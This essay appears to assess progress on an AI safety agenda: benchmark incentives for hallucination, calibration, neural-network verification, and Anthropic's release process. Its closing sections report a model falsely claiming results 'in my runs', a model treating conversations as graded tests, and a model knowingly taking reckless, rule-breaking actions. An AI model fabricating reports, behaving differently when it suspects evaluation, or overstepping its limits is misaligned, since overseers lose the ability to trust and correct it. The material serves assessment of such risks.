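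Later training could in principle teach models to reply this way. According to the second part of the argument, it often doesn't because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with even a 5% chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks that the 2025 paper examined, nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for declining. A developer who wants to rank high has a reason to prefer the model that guesses.

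The 2026 article illustrates this by comparing two OpenAI models on a test of factual knowledge. o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer mistakes because it often declined to answer, but its accuracy was slightly lower. The check for agreement between two answers also lowered accuracy, from 49% to 42%, so it would look like a step backwards on an ordinary leaderboard even though it removed about two-thirds of GPT-5's errors.

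The proposed remedy is to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points and declining earns 0, the expected score of an answer with a chance p of being right is:

p − (1 − p)L

The expected gain is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3 points, answering raises the expected score only above 75% confidence. At 80% the expected gain is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, and at 70% the expected loss is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 points. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 9 puts it at 90%. Many human examinations have used penalties like these. Kalai and his co-authors wanted them in the main benchmarks, because a few specialised hallucination tests would not outweigh all the others that reward guessing.

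### Replies to the argument

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that better grading cannot solve the problem, because a language model cannot detect when its statements lack a basis in fact. On this view, "I don't know" is just another phrase the model produces in contexts like those where people use it. The evidence on self-evaluation and repeated sampling counts against the strong form of this claim. Checking whether two answers agree removes most of GPT-5's errors and keeps most of its correct answers, which would not happen if models had no information about their own reliability. The objection is stronger for mistakes a model makes consistently, because comparing its answers does not reveal them.

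Another reply is a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. Kalai and his co-authors answer that a system could avoid hallucinating by replying only from a fixed database and a calculator and saying "I don't know" to everything else, though it would be a poor assistant. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* makes the same point, that models can avoid these errors by declining to answer. The two positions are compatible if the proof applies only to models that must give a substantive answer every time.

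*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that a new marking scheme changes what a model learns only where developers also train on the benchmark. The other 2026 article argues that developers choose data, designs and training methods partly by their effect on benchmark scores, so marking can influence a model that never trains on the test. Neither side has an experiment that follows a change in marking through to a finished commercial model.

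Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, raises a commercial objection, reported in Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease*. He thinks users would soon abandon a chatbot that said it didn't know the answer to 30% of their questions, and adds that measuring uncertainty properly could require much more computing. If he is right, companies would have a reason to prefer confident models even if benchmarks were reformed.

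The most damaging evidence comes from *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, which tested whether models can follow the rule once they know it. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all declined more often as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly often enough. With a penalty of either 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question.

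The smaller open models Moon tested hardly responded to the threshold in the scoring rule. He gave them 1,000 short factual questions with the rule attached. When he added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", the share of questions they declined rose from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the share by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. The models were mostly reacting to the wording, so the 91% alone doesn't show that they were being careful.

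Moon also told the models how likely a proposed answer was to be right, so that they only had to compare two numbers. They still barely took account of the threshold, scoring 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means following it exactly. Poor self-knowledge therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Larger models can also be too cautious. Moon cites research by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. *I-CALM* (2026) told unchanged models the payoffs and found that they responded far more to the reward for declining than to the penalty for errors.

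The diagnosis of the marking schemes is convincing, since it follows from simple arithmetic and a list of benchmarks. The remedy is less certain, because stating a penalty in the question is not enough to make today's models act on it. They would probably have to learn to do so in training.

### Current models on short questions

The field has begun to change how it scores models. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent testing company, launched AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of difficult factual questions in many subjects. It rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. Scores run from −100 to 100, and 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, the company later added it to its main index and dropped three older tests, including one of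 the right-or-wrong benchmarks that Kalai and his co-authors had listed.

When the benchmark launched, the best models scored only slightly above 0. By late 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The company has changed the benchmark since the launch, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the improvement is large.

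Better knowledge explains part of it. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, and its score of 46 implies that it got about 22% wrong and declined about 10%. When it didn't answer correctly, it was about twice as likely to give a wrong answer as to decline. A low rate of false answers doesn't prove quality either, because a model can achieve one by refusing nearly everything. On an earlier version of the board, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for a tiny model with about a billion weights.

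ConfidenceBench measures stated probabilities more directly. ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 new multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that no model could have seen them in training. Some required careful calculation or imagining how objects move. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book or a fact that almost nobody could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each of 15 models answered every question three times and stated a probability from 0 to 100%.

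A model that guessed at random among the four options and always stated 25% confidence would be perfectly calibrated and have a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). Five of the 15 models scored worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, with 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest models at the time. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same generation, and GPT-5 did better with more reasoning.

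The best models usually recognised the unknowable questions and stated about 25% confidence, but they guessed right more often than that. This underconfidence is a mild fault, and in most uses it is safer than overconfidence. The comparison between models and people is weak because it relies on one volunteer, and a good Brier score partly reflects getting the answers right. Even so, the results show that some models can give useful probabilities on short questions they have not seen before.

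### Unfamiliar conditions and long tasks

ARCHES wanted confidence reports for situations that developers had not met before. One way to prepare for these is to correct a model's confidence from outside, using questions with known answers, and let it answer only when the corrected confidence is above a threshold. Moon tried this with self-evaluation. At a threshold of 50%, the method clearly beat the models' own decisions about when to decline, when the questions used for the correction came from the same collection as the test. When he made the correction with one collection and applied it to another, the method did worse at a threshold of 75% than offering the models the "I abstain" reply. Both collections contained short factual questions, so the change was small compared with the step from laboratory tests to a new kind of system.

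Long tasks are harder still, because the model must predict the result of work it has not yet done. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, using open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. They asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two sessions, and to give a probability for each. Over the next three weeks, copies of the model worked on the problems with web search, computing tools and other copies as reviewers. The researchers set aside 13 problems that turned out to be solved already or badly stated.

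The model solved 9 of the remaining 87, with proofs or counterexamples that a computer checked. This is a remarkable mathematical result, but the model's own probabilities implied that it would solve about 54.

| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
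| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The ECE was 0.513, ten times that of the overconfident model in the first example. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 the model would have scored by stating 50% every time. The model had often found a promising way to simplify a problem and treated this as nearly a proof.

The model's stated chances of success ranked the problems (AUROC 0.714) much better than they predicted how many it would solve. It solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, or about 24%, and 5 of the other 70, or about 7%. A mathematician could sensibly use the stated chances to decide which problems to try first, but not to predict how many attempts would succeed.

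The experiment covers one model and one field. The model chose the problems and left out any it rated below 50%, so the results don't test its lower estimates. Several problems had related solutions, so the 9 successes count as fewer than 9 independent ones. These limitations don't come close to explaining the gap between 62% and 10%.

### The grade: partly delivered

Researchers have partly delivered the method half of Direction 2. On short questions, the best models give probabilities that are about as good as a careful person's, and developers can train for calibration with a mathematically sound reward. But the claim requires calibration to hold on unfamiliar kinds of question, and it weakens when the questions change. It also broke down in the one long task described here.

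ConfidenceBench provides the best evidence for a higher grade because its questions were new and deliberately odd, though they were multiple-choice and took a minute each to answer. The results on the conjectures support a lower grade, but the model's confidence still helped predict which problems it could solve.

The methods are still weakest in unfamiliar situations, as they were when Leike and colleagues wrote in 2018, but they now apply to a wider range of questions. In 2018 they mostly adjusted classifiers with a fixed list of possible answers. A user can now ask a general-purpose model how sure it is about almost anything, including its chance of completing a piece of research, and the figure it gives is often useful for ranking even when the percentage itself is wrong.

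ARCHES also asked for systems that allow for their own miscalibration, and this request has been met only in small part. Researchers can measure and correct a model's overconfidence from outside if they have enough similar questions with known answers, but ARCHES asked for the system to do this itself. The best models in ConfidenceBench took a step towards this by recognising unknowable questions. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra had little record of success on conjectures like these before it began, much like Charlie in the ARCHES example, who had no track record. It did not lower its estimates for this reason, as a system aware of its own imperfect calibration would have done.

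## Grading formal verification: what can be proved about a learned system?

ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's prediction of how many conjectures it would settle was far off, but a computer checked its result for each of the nine it did settle, so nobody had to take those results on trust. The goal of Direction 3 is the same kind of certainty about machine-learning systems themselves. The half of this direction that concerns methods counts as delivered if researchers can prove useful properties of neural networks as large as those in use.

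### Proving that small changes do no harm

Most proofs about neural networks concern local robustness, meaning that the network's answer stays correct for every input within a distance ε of a given input x. For images, ε usually limits how far each colour value can move. If ε is 8/255, a value on the usual 0 to 255 scale can rise or fall by up to 8. A small 32-by-32-pixel image has 3,072 colour values, so the number of allowed variants has nearly 3,800 digits, and testing can cover only a tiny fraction of these variants.

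A very small network shows how such a proof works. It uses ReLU, a common function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero:

output = 0.3 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Suppose a positive output is the correct answer, the original input is (0.5, 0.5) and ε is 0.1. Each coordinate can then lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and the task is to prove that the output stays positive.

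The method that needs the least computation, interval bounds, tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. The difference between the inputs lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 0.2. If both reached 0.2, the output would be 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.1, so the proof fails. But they can't both reach 0.2, because one ReLU is positive only when x₁ is larger and the other only when x₂ is larger. Splitting the problem into those two cases lets the proof succeed.

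| Case | ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | ReLU(x₂ − x₁) | Lowest possible output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 | −0.1 |
| x₁ is at least x₂ | 0 to 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| x₂ is at least x₁ | 0 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.1 |

The output is at least 0.1 in both cases, which completes the proof.

Linear bounds get the same result without splitting, by keeping track of how each quantity depends on the inputs. One ReLU receives z = x₁ − x₂, which lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so its output is at most 0.5z + 0.1. The other receives −z, so its output is at most −0.5z + 0.1. The z terms cancel when the bounds are added, so together the ReLUs subtract at most 0.2. In larger networks the bounds are rarely this exact, and tools also need to split cases.

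### Why exact answers are expensive

Critch and Krueger cite Reluplex, a 2017 method by Katz and colleagues. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for finding numbers that satisfy linear equations and inequalities. Reluplex looks for an input that breaks the desired property, at first ignoring the rule that links each ReLU's input to its output. It then repairs the ReLUs that violate the rule. If one keeps needing repair, Reluplex splits the problem into a case where that ReLU's input is positive and a case where it is not. If no case yields an input that breaks the property, the property holds.

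Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Each network had five inputs and 300 ReLU neurons. Some questions took seconds to resolve, others took days, and a few never finished. 300 ReLUs can produce up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, roughly 2 followed by 90 zeros, so Reluplex has to rule out most of them without examining each one.

They also proved that the problem is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it. But if P differs from NP, as most computer scientists believe, no method can solve every case of the problem in time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size.

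Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of test problems that shows why verification is difficult. Each problem starts as a 3-SAT puzzle, which asks whether some choice of true and false values can satisfy a long list of short conditions. The designer turned each puzzle into a small ReLU network that can reach a certain output only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

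Researchers had long assumed that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case, an assumption called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Together with translations like this one, it implied that verification takes exponential time on the hardest networks. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), so that lower bound has lost its support. However, P versus NP is still open, and network verification is still NP-complete. A faster algorithm for 3-SAT also doesn't necessarily give a faster verifier, because translating a network into a 3-SAT puzzle can make the problem much larger.

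### Bounds with branching, and certified training

The best current tools combine linear bounds with splitting, roughly as follows:

1. Search for a counterexample by repeatedly adjusting the input to make the output worse.
2. If the search finds none, calculate bounds layer by layer and stop if they prove the property.
3. Otherwise, pick a ReLU whose input could still be positive or negative, split on it, and calculate tighter bounds for each case.
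4. Continue until the bounds prove every case, a counterexample turns up or time runs out.

A ReLU needs no splitting if its input cannot change sign within the allowed range, so a small ε makes verification much easier. The difficulty also depends on how the network is written. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen contributed problems to the contest by rewriting existing networks so that more of their ReLUs could change sign, which made them harder to verify even though they compute exactly the same function.

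Developers can make proofs easier with certified training, which rewards a network for good provable bounds as well as correct answers, but this lowers accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten categories, on which ordinary networks get more than 95% right. With ε at 2/255, one certified network classified 83.5% of the images correctly, and its answers were both correct and provably robust for 66.0%. For a network trained for the larger limit of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Even on networks trained in this way, the leading tool could not settle about 5% of 60,000 questions within 1,000 seconds.

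Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's interior altogether. The developer adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the network on each, and takes the most common answer. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues proved that this answer cannot change within a certain distance of the original input:

distance = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p is a lower limit on how often the winning answer comes up, and Φ⁻¹ converts p into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. When σ is 0.5, the distance is 0.64 if p is 90% and 1.16 if p is 99%.

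The method works on a network of any size, because it only needs to run the network. In 2019 it certified 49% of answers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, against changes of up to 0.5, and in 2022 Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71%. That is major progress, but a change of 0.5 is small. Spread evenly over a typical ImageNet photograph, it moves each colour value by about a third of one step on the 0 to 255 scale. The guarantee applies to the majority answer, not to a single run of the network, and it holds only with high statistical confidence because p is estimated from a sample.

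### The verification contest

Researchers have held the VNN-COMP contest every year since 2020, so every edition came after ARCHES. The 2026 contest compared 13 tools on 3,373 questions in its main track. Each question consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. Tools earned 10 points for a correct verdict and lost 150 for a wrong one.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 questions, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 settled. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. One of α,β-CROWN's verdicts counted as wrong, and none of Vibecheck's did.

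The aircraft networks from 2017 are still in the contest, now with a limit of about two minutes per question. The contest also now covers properties well beyond robustness to noise, such as whether a controller keeps a quadrotor drone stable, or whether an aircraft maintenance network always predicts a shorter remaining life for a part when its sensor readings get worse. A company that deploys a small network in a machine could have good reason to want such properties proved.

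But 94% overstates how much of the general problem the tools can solve. The people who propose the questions choose them to suit the time limits, and almost a third come from a single language collection whose networks have only about 4,000 weights. There, a language model turns a sentence into 30 numbers, and a small classifier then decides, for instance, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The proof covers the classifier over a range of those numbers, but not the language model that produces them.

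The verifiers also have bugs. NeuralSAT came fourth even though 94 of its verdicts were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Another tool had 955 such verdicts, partly because of a last-minute programming error. Most tools report that a property holds without giving a proof that a separate program could check. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal for the contest. Many verification algorithms also assume exact arithmetic, whereas real networks run on rounded numbers.

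### How far the networks are from frontier models

The largest network in the 2026 contest, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million weights. The 18 questions about it concern changes to an image, from changing a single pixel to changing every pixel slightly. GPT-3, which OpenAI published the same week CHAI announced ARCHES, has 175 billion weights, about 1,270 times as many. Developers of today's leading models usually keep the models' sizes secret.

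The comparison is worse for transformers that classify images. Those in the contest's ViT collection have at most 76,000 weights, two or three layers and an accuracy of about 60% on CIFAR-10. GPT-3, also a transformer, has more than two million times as many weights. The image generators in another collection, some of them built with transformers, have up to 68 million weights, but only five inputs vary in the questions about them. Transformers are harder to bound than simple ReLU networks because their attention components multiply quantities that all depend on the input.

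Verification has not kept pace with the growth of language models. In 2018, when Leike and colleagues reported proofs for networks with over a million weights, one of the largest language models was BERT, with 340 million. The largest models were then a few hundred times bigger than the largest networks in verification research. Verified networks have since grown about a hundredfold, but GPT-3 alone is more than a thousand times bigger than the largest of them.

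Language models are hard to verify for reasons besides their size. Their input is words, and swapping one word for another is not a small numerical change. Their output is often an essay or a program, with no single correct answer to preserve. A proof that a chatbot's reply stays the same when a user makes a spelling mistake would be useful, but it would provide almost no evidence about whether the chatbot was dangerous.

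### Proofs built from explanations

Standard verifiers treat a network as a large set of arithmetic operations. In 2024 Gross and colleagues tried to shorten proofs by using what researchers had learned about how a network works. They studied small transformers trained to output the largest number in a sequence, and proved lower bounds on the transformers' accuracy.

The most direct way to prove something about a network is to run it on every possible input. Sequences of four numbers, each with 64 possible values, require nearly 17 million runs, and each additional number in the sequence multiplies the total by 64. An explanation of how the network works can cover many inputs at once. If the attention component always gives most weight to the largest number and the rest of the network copies that number to the output, a proof can check these two mechanisms instead of every sequence.

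Gross and colleagues wrote 102 versions of such proofs and tried them on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs needed more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave better guarantees. This gives circuit analysis a test that does not depend on whether an explanation sounds convincing.

The main obstacle was the part of the network that the explanation left out, whose weights contained small irregularities with no apparent pattern. In practice these mostly cancelled out, but a short proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all push the answer in the wrong direction. Over several steps, these worst-case errors add up until the guarantee is weak. Researchers can explain much less of a large language model than of these tiny models, so the approach is a long way from producing a useful guarantee for a deployed system.

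### Guaranteed safe AI

A different group of researchers proposed to prove things about an AI system's effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose 17 co-authors include the well-known AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that guarantees that the system meets the specification.

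For a system that balances a power grid, for example, the world model might describe how demand, generators and transmission lines behave, and how uncertain each is. The specification might allow at most a one in 10,000 chance of a major blackout in a year. The verifier would have to show that the system stays within that limit in every situation the world model allows. The guarantee can be an outright proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure.

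The argument for this approach is very close to the assurance argument ARCHES makes for Direction 3. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that testers can miss serious faults, and that users bypassed ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its release despite months of evaluation. They add that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that engineers with a better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Their argument is much more detailed than the one in ARCHES, but the approach is a research proposal and not a working system.

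### The British programme changes course

The largest attempt to build such systems is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research. David Dalrymple, lead author on the 2024 proposal, was the programme's first director. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy under mathematical guarantees, and so help build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper".

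The programme has since moved away from that aim. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the project because general-purpose models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA redirected the £18 million for this work to software tools for modelling and proof.

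It then cancelled the next phase of applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, that phase was meant to demonstrate a much safer way of offering AI than a general chat service. The plan had allowed for the possibility that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available, but they did.

Nora Ammann, the programme's current director, sets out its new direction in *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan from May 2026. She considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. It aims to help large numbers of AI agents produce verified software and hardware. One early idea was a verified firewall to protect power grids and water systems from attack. The programme is due to end in 2027.

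The new aim has a precedent. HACMS, an American military project, built software with verified components, including the core of an operating system. The software withstood determined attacks by security experts on real vehicles, including a helicopter with people on board. But this kind of work protects against attackers who use AI, and does not prove that the AI itself is safe, which was the purpose of Direction 3 and of the original programme.

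### Proofs about the code that models write

Proving facts about code is different from proving facts about the network that wrote it. A program, unlike a network, consists of explicit instructions, and a language model can write a proof alongside them. If a small, trusted checker accepts the proof, the program meets its specification whether or not the model is honest or competent, although the model remains as opaque as before.

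Success rates depend on the language. In Dafny, an automatic solver fills in many of the steps, while Lean usually needs each step spelled out. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a 2026 study, cites results from a 2025 benchmark in which models wrote programs and proofs for given specifications. In Dafny, 82.2% of the problems were solved by at least one model, compared with 26.8% in Lean. GPT-5 alone solved 17.9% of the Lean problems.

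By October 2026 the figures for Lean were very different. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, used Anthropic's Fable 5 without extra training. A main agent divided each problem among other agents, sometimes more than 300, and a separate program checked the final proof. The system proved or disproved almost every statement in several collections.

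| Collection | Earlier result | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench, 782 programs | 68% in 2024 | 92.7% |
| VERINA, 189 tasks in Lean | 4.9% in 2025 | 100% |
| AlgoVeri, 77 tasks in Lean | 62.3% earlier in 2026 | 100% |
| NTP4VC, 600 tasks in Lean | 3.0% earlier in 2026 | 99.5% |

The 2026 figures for the three Lean collections include statements that the system disproved, so they are not fully comparable with the earlier ones. The early result for DafnyBench comes from *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) and the later one from *AxDafny* (2026). The speed of change is clearest in *AlgoVeri* (2026), which described Lean as a significant barrier for language models in February 2026. Eight months later, its Lean tasks were no longer a useful test.

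Ganguly and colleagues therefore made a harder collection. They had AI write programs in Rust, then translated the programs into Lean and generated statements about them. The system proved 52.7% of 2,000 statements within half an hour each. It proved 84.1% of statements about unusual inputs but only 31.0% of explicit contracts, which set out what a program must deliver. The programs were solutions to programming puzzles, so they were still much shorter than most commercial software.

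These results are impressive, but they do not raise the grade for Direction 3, because the method claim concerns proofs about neural networks. They could still help indirectly, since ARCHES also called for trustworthy software for checking proofs and turning programs into machine instructions, and AI could now produce much of it. Vibecheck is an early example of AI speeding up verification research, although nobody has yet proved Vibecheck itself correct.

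### Can anyone specify "safe"?

The most common objection to guaranteed safe AI is that nobody can write a specification of safety for the open world. A proof that a system will never harm people needs a formal definition of harm and a model of every way the system could cause it. A chatbot can cause harm through what its users decide to do with its answers, so the model would have to include human psychology, politics and much else. If the model leaves out one important route, the proof can be valid while the system does great damage.

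This problem arises even when verifying code for simple tasks. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the result be at least zero. A program that always returns 0 passes, although the right answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) looked for such gaps in AI-written programs.

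They first reproduced an existing method with Claude Opus 4.7 on a set of short programming tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted ones contained no statement of what the result should be. For these, Dafny had mostly proved basic facts, such as that the program eventually stops. They then tested their own method, which requires every proof to refer to a separately written specification. Between 11% and 15% of its verified Rust programs still failed hidden tests. These failures may not all have come from bad specifications, but verification clearly had not guaranteed that the programs were correct.

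A specification can also be accurate but omit something important. In *AxDafny*, 52 of 100 medium-difficulty programs passed verification, but only 6 of those also passed the original tests. Of the rest, 44 were too slow and 2 used too much memory, and the proofs had covered neither speed nor memory use.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm is hard to formalise. They suggest using several specifications at once, or assigning probabilities to a range of possible ones, and defining harm separately for each context. They also want the world model to be cautious, allowing for more outcomes than are likely to occur. ARCHES had already answered the difficulty in another way, using the example of a bridge to argue that a formal argument exposes the assumptions it depends on. Ammann's plan uses the same reasoning. She expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as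 AI takes over the proofs, and she wants tools that help people examine these.

These replies work well for systems with a narrow job. Engineers can specify safe pressures for a boiler or safe distances between aircraft, and a guarantee about those is valuable even if it covers nothing else. The replies work much less well for a general-purpose system that can talk to anyone and run any program. ARCHES was concerned with whether a system would overthrow human society, and nobody has come close to writing a specification for that.

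### Keeping some criteria secret

Critch and Krueger's proposal to withhold some verification criteria fits this evidence well. The hidden tests in *Verified but Vacuous* caught faults that the visible specifications had missed. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar precaution, in which teams had to choose their tools' settings before the final test sets became public. Ganguly and colleagues also had one agent fix each statement before another tried to prove it, so the prover could not make its task easier.

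Secret formal specifications are harder to use than secret tests because, as the results of certified training suggest, a network usually has to be trained with a property in mind before anyone can prove it. If the developers did not know the property, the verifier may well run out of time, which would not show that the network has a fault. The assessor would learn something definite only if the verifier found a counterexample, and an ordinary test can also provide one.

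Secrecy also prevents outsiders from pointing out mistakes in the specification, and a developer who can resubmit a system after each failure will gradually learn the hidden criteria. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the kind of property that systems must satisfy but withhold the exact cases. Researchers have partly met the request in ARCHES. They now routinely withhold tests, but they have not tried the withheld formal specifications that ARCHES described.

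### Partly delivered, for small networks and narrow properties

Researchers have partly delivered the method half of Direction 3. They can prove precise and useful facts about networks with thousands or millions of weights, and the best tools settle most of the questions in a demanding annual contest. But researchers cannot do this for the models most people now call AI, and most of the properties they prove concern small changes to an input.

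ARCHES was concerned with powerful systems, and the guarantees for these are either missing or too narrow to help show whether a system is dangerous. No leading developer is known to have based a release on such a proof, which also counts against a higher grade. The case for a higher grade is that people do deploy small networks, for example in aircraft systems and industrial controllers, and that randomised smoothing works at any size. The claim is arguably met for such uses.

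The grade was the same in 2018. Since then the tools have become much faster and can handle more kinds of network, but the largest models have grown faster than the tools have improved. Proofs about AI-written code have advanced far more in the past two years than proofs about the networks that write it. If that continues, developers may soon be able to verify much of the software around a powerful model but still be unable to verify the model itself.

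## Did the methods reach decisions to deploy?

The three assurance claims concern the model itself and the decision to release it, though verified software around a powerful model would also be useful. ARCHES called for the release decision to draw on inspection, a calibrated probability and a formal argument. Anthropic publishes enough of its reasoning for readers to judge all three. It issues a system card describing its tests with each new model, and a regular risk report covering all its models. Grades based on these documents apply only to Anthropic, and OpenAI or Google DeepMind might merit different ones.

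### The argument behind a release

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting. It divides a main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, so critics can find the weakest part. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains such an argument about misalignment, with eight main claims. The first is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to act undetected. Others are that known misalignment should do little harm and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report also lists ways the argument could fail, for example if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

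When Anthropic releases a new model, it checks which of these claims the model weakens. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. The model was better than its predecessors at some covert tasks, and staff had used it for less time, so there was less evidence about its behaviour. Anthropic judged that neither change made much difference and kept its overall risk rating at "low".

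### What inspection contributed

Inspecting the model's activations affected how Anthropic released Fable 5.1. A probe on those activations screens all traffic and flags anything related to cybersecurity, and a separate language model then helps decide whether to block it. On most interfaces, an older model answers the blocked requests, so attackers get no more help than that model would give. This let Anthropic offer the public a model whose full cyber abilities it considers too risky for general use. But the probe detects what users are trying to do, not whether the system itself is dangerous, which is what Direction 1 was meant to reveal.

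For that purpose Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into descriptions. A Claude model used it to review conversations that had already raised concern, looking for differences between what the model under review represented internally and what it wrote. In one conversation, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that one version won decisively "in my runs", although it had no way to run code. A reader could tell from the conversation that the result was false, but the descriptions suggested that the model also represented it as invented. This matters because deliberate fabrication is a worse sign than a mistake.

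In another case, the model behaved well through months of simulated conversations with a user who had become dependent on it. The descriptions suggested that it viewed the conversations as a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned grading. Its good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of how it would treat a real user.

Anthropic found no sign of significant misalignment in this review. However, the activations came from an early version of the model, and the investigator examined conversations that behavioural monitoring had flagged. Such a review can help explain suspicious behaviour, but it is unlikely to find a danger that has no outward sign, the kind ARCHES most wanted inspection to find.

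Worrying findings do not necessarily prevent a release either. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 even though it reported in the model's June 2026 system card that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a task, and that inspection indicated the model was aware it was breaking the rules.

Interpretability researchers have also taken part in a formal check before a model's internal release. According to *Section 4a*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic set aside 24 hours for alignment tests before letting staff use the model in tools that let it act on its own. Specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about 12 assessments in parallel. They found no coherent misaligned goals but missed the most concerning behaviours.

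### Ratings in words

Anthropic has given its overall rating of the risk from misalignment in words.

| Models assessed | Overall rating |
|---|---|
| Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than before |
| Models in the August 2026 risk report | Low |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Low |

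The first rating comes from *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which Anthropic published with a review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The Opus 4.6 rating comes from Anthropic's report on sabotage by that model, and the Mythos Preview rating comes from Anthropic's risk update for that model.

Anthropic changed the rating from "very low" to "low" after learning how its models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, although it thought its arguments probably still supported a lower rating. This sensibly allowed for the possibility that the arguments were wrong. But nobody can test the calibration of "very low" or tell how wrong it was, because one reader may take it to mean one chance in 100 and another one in 100,000.

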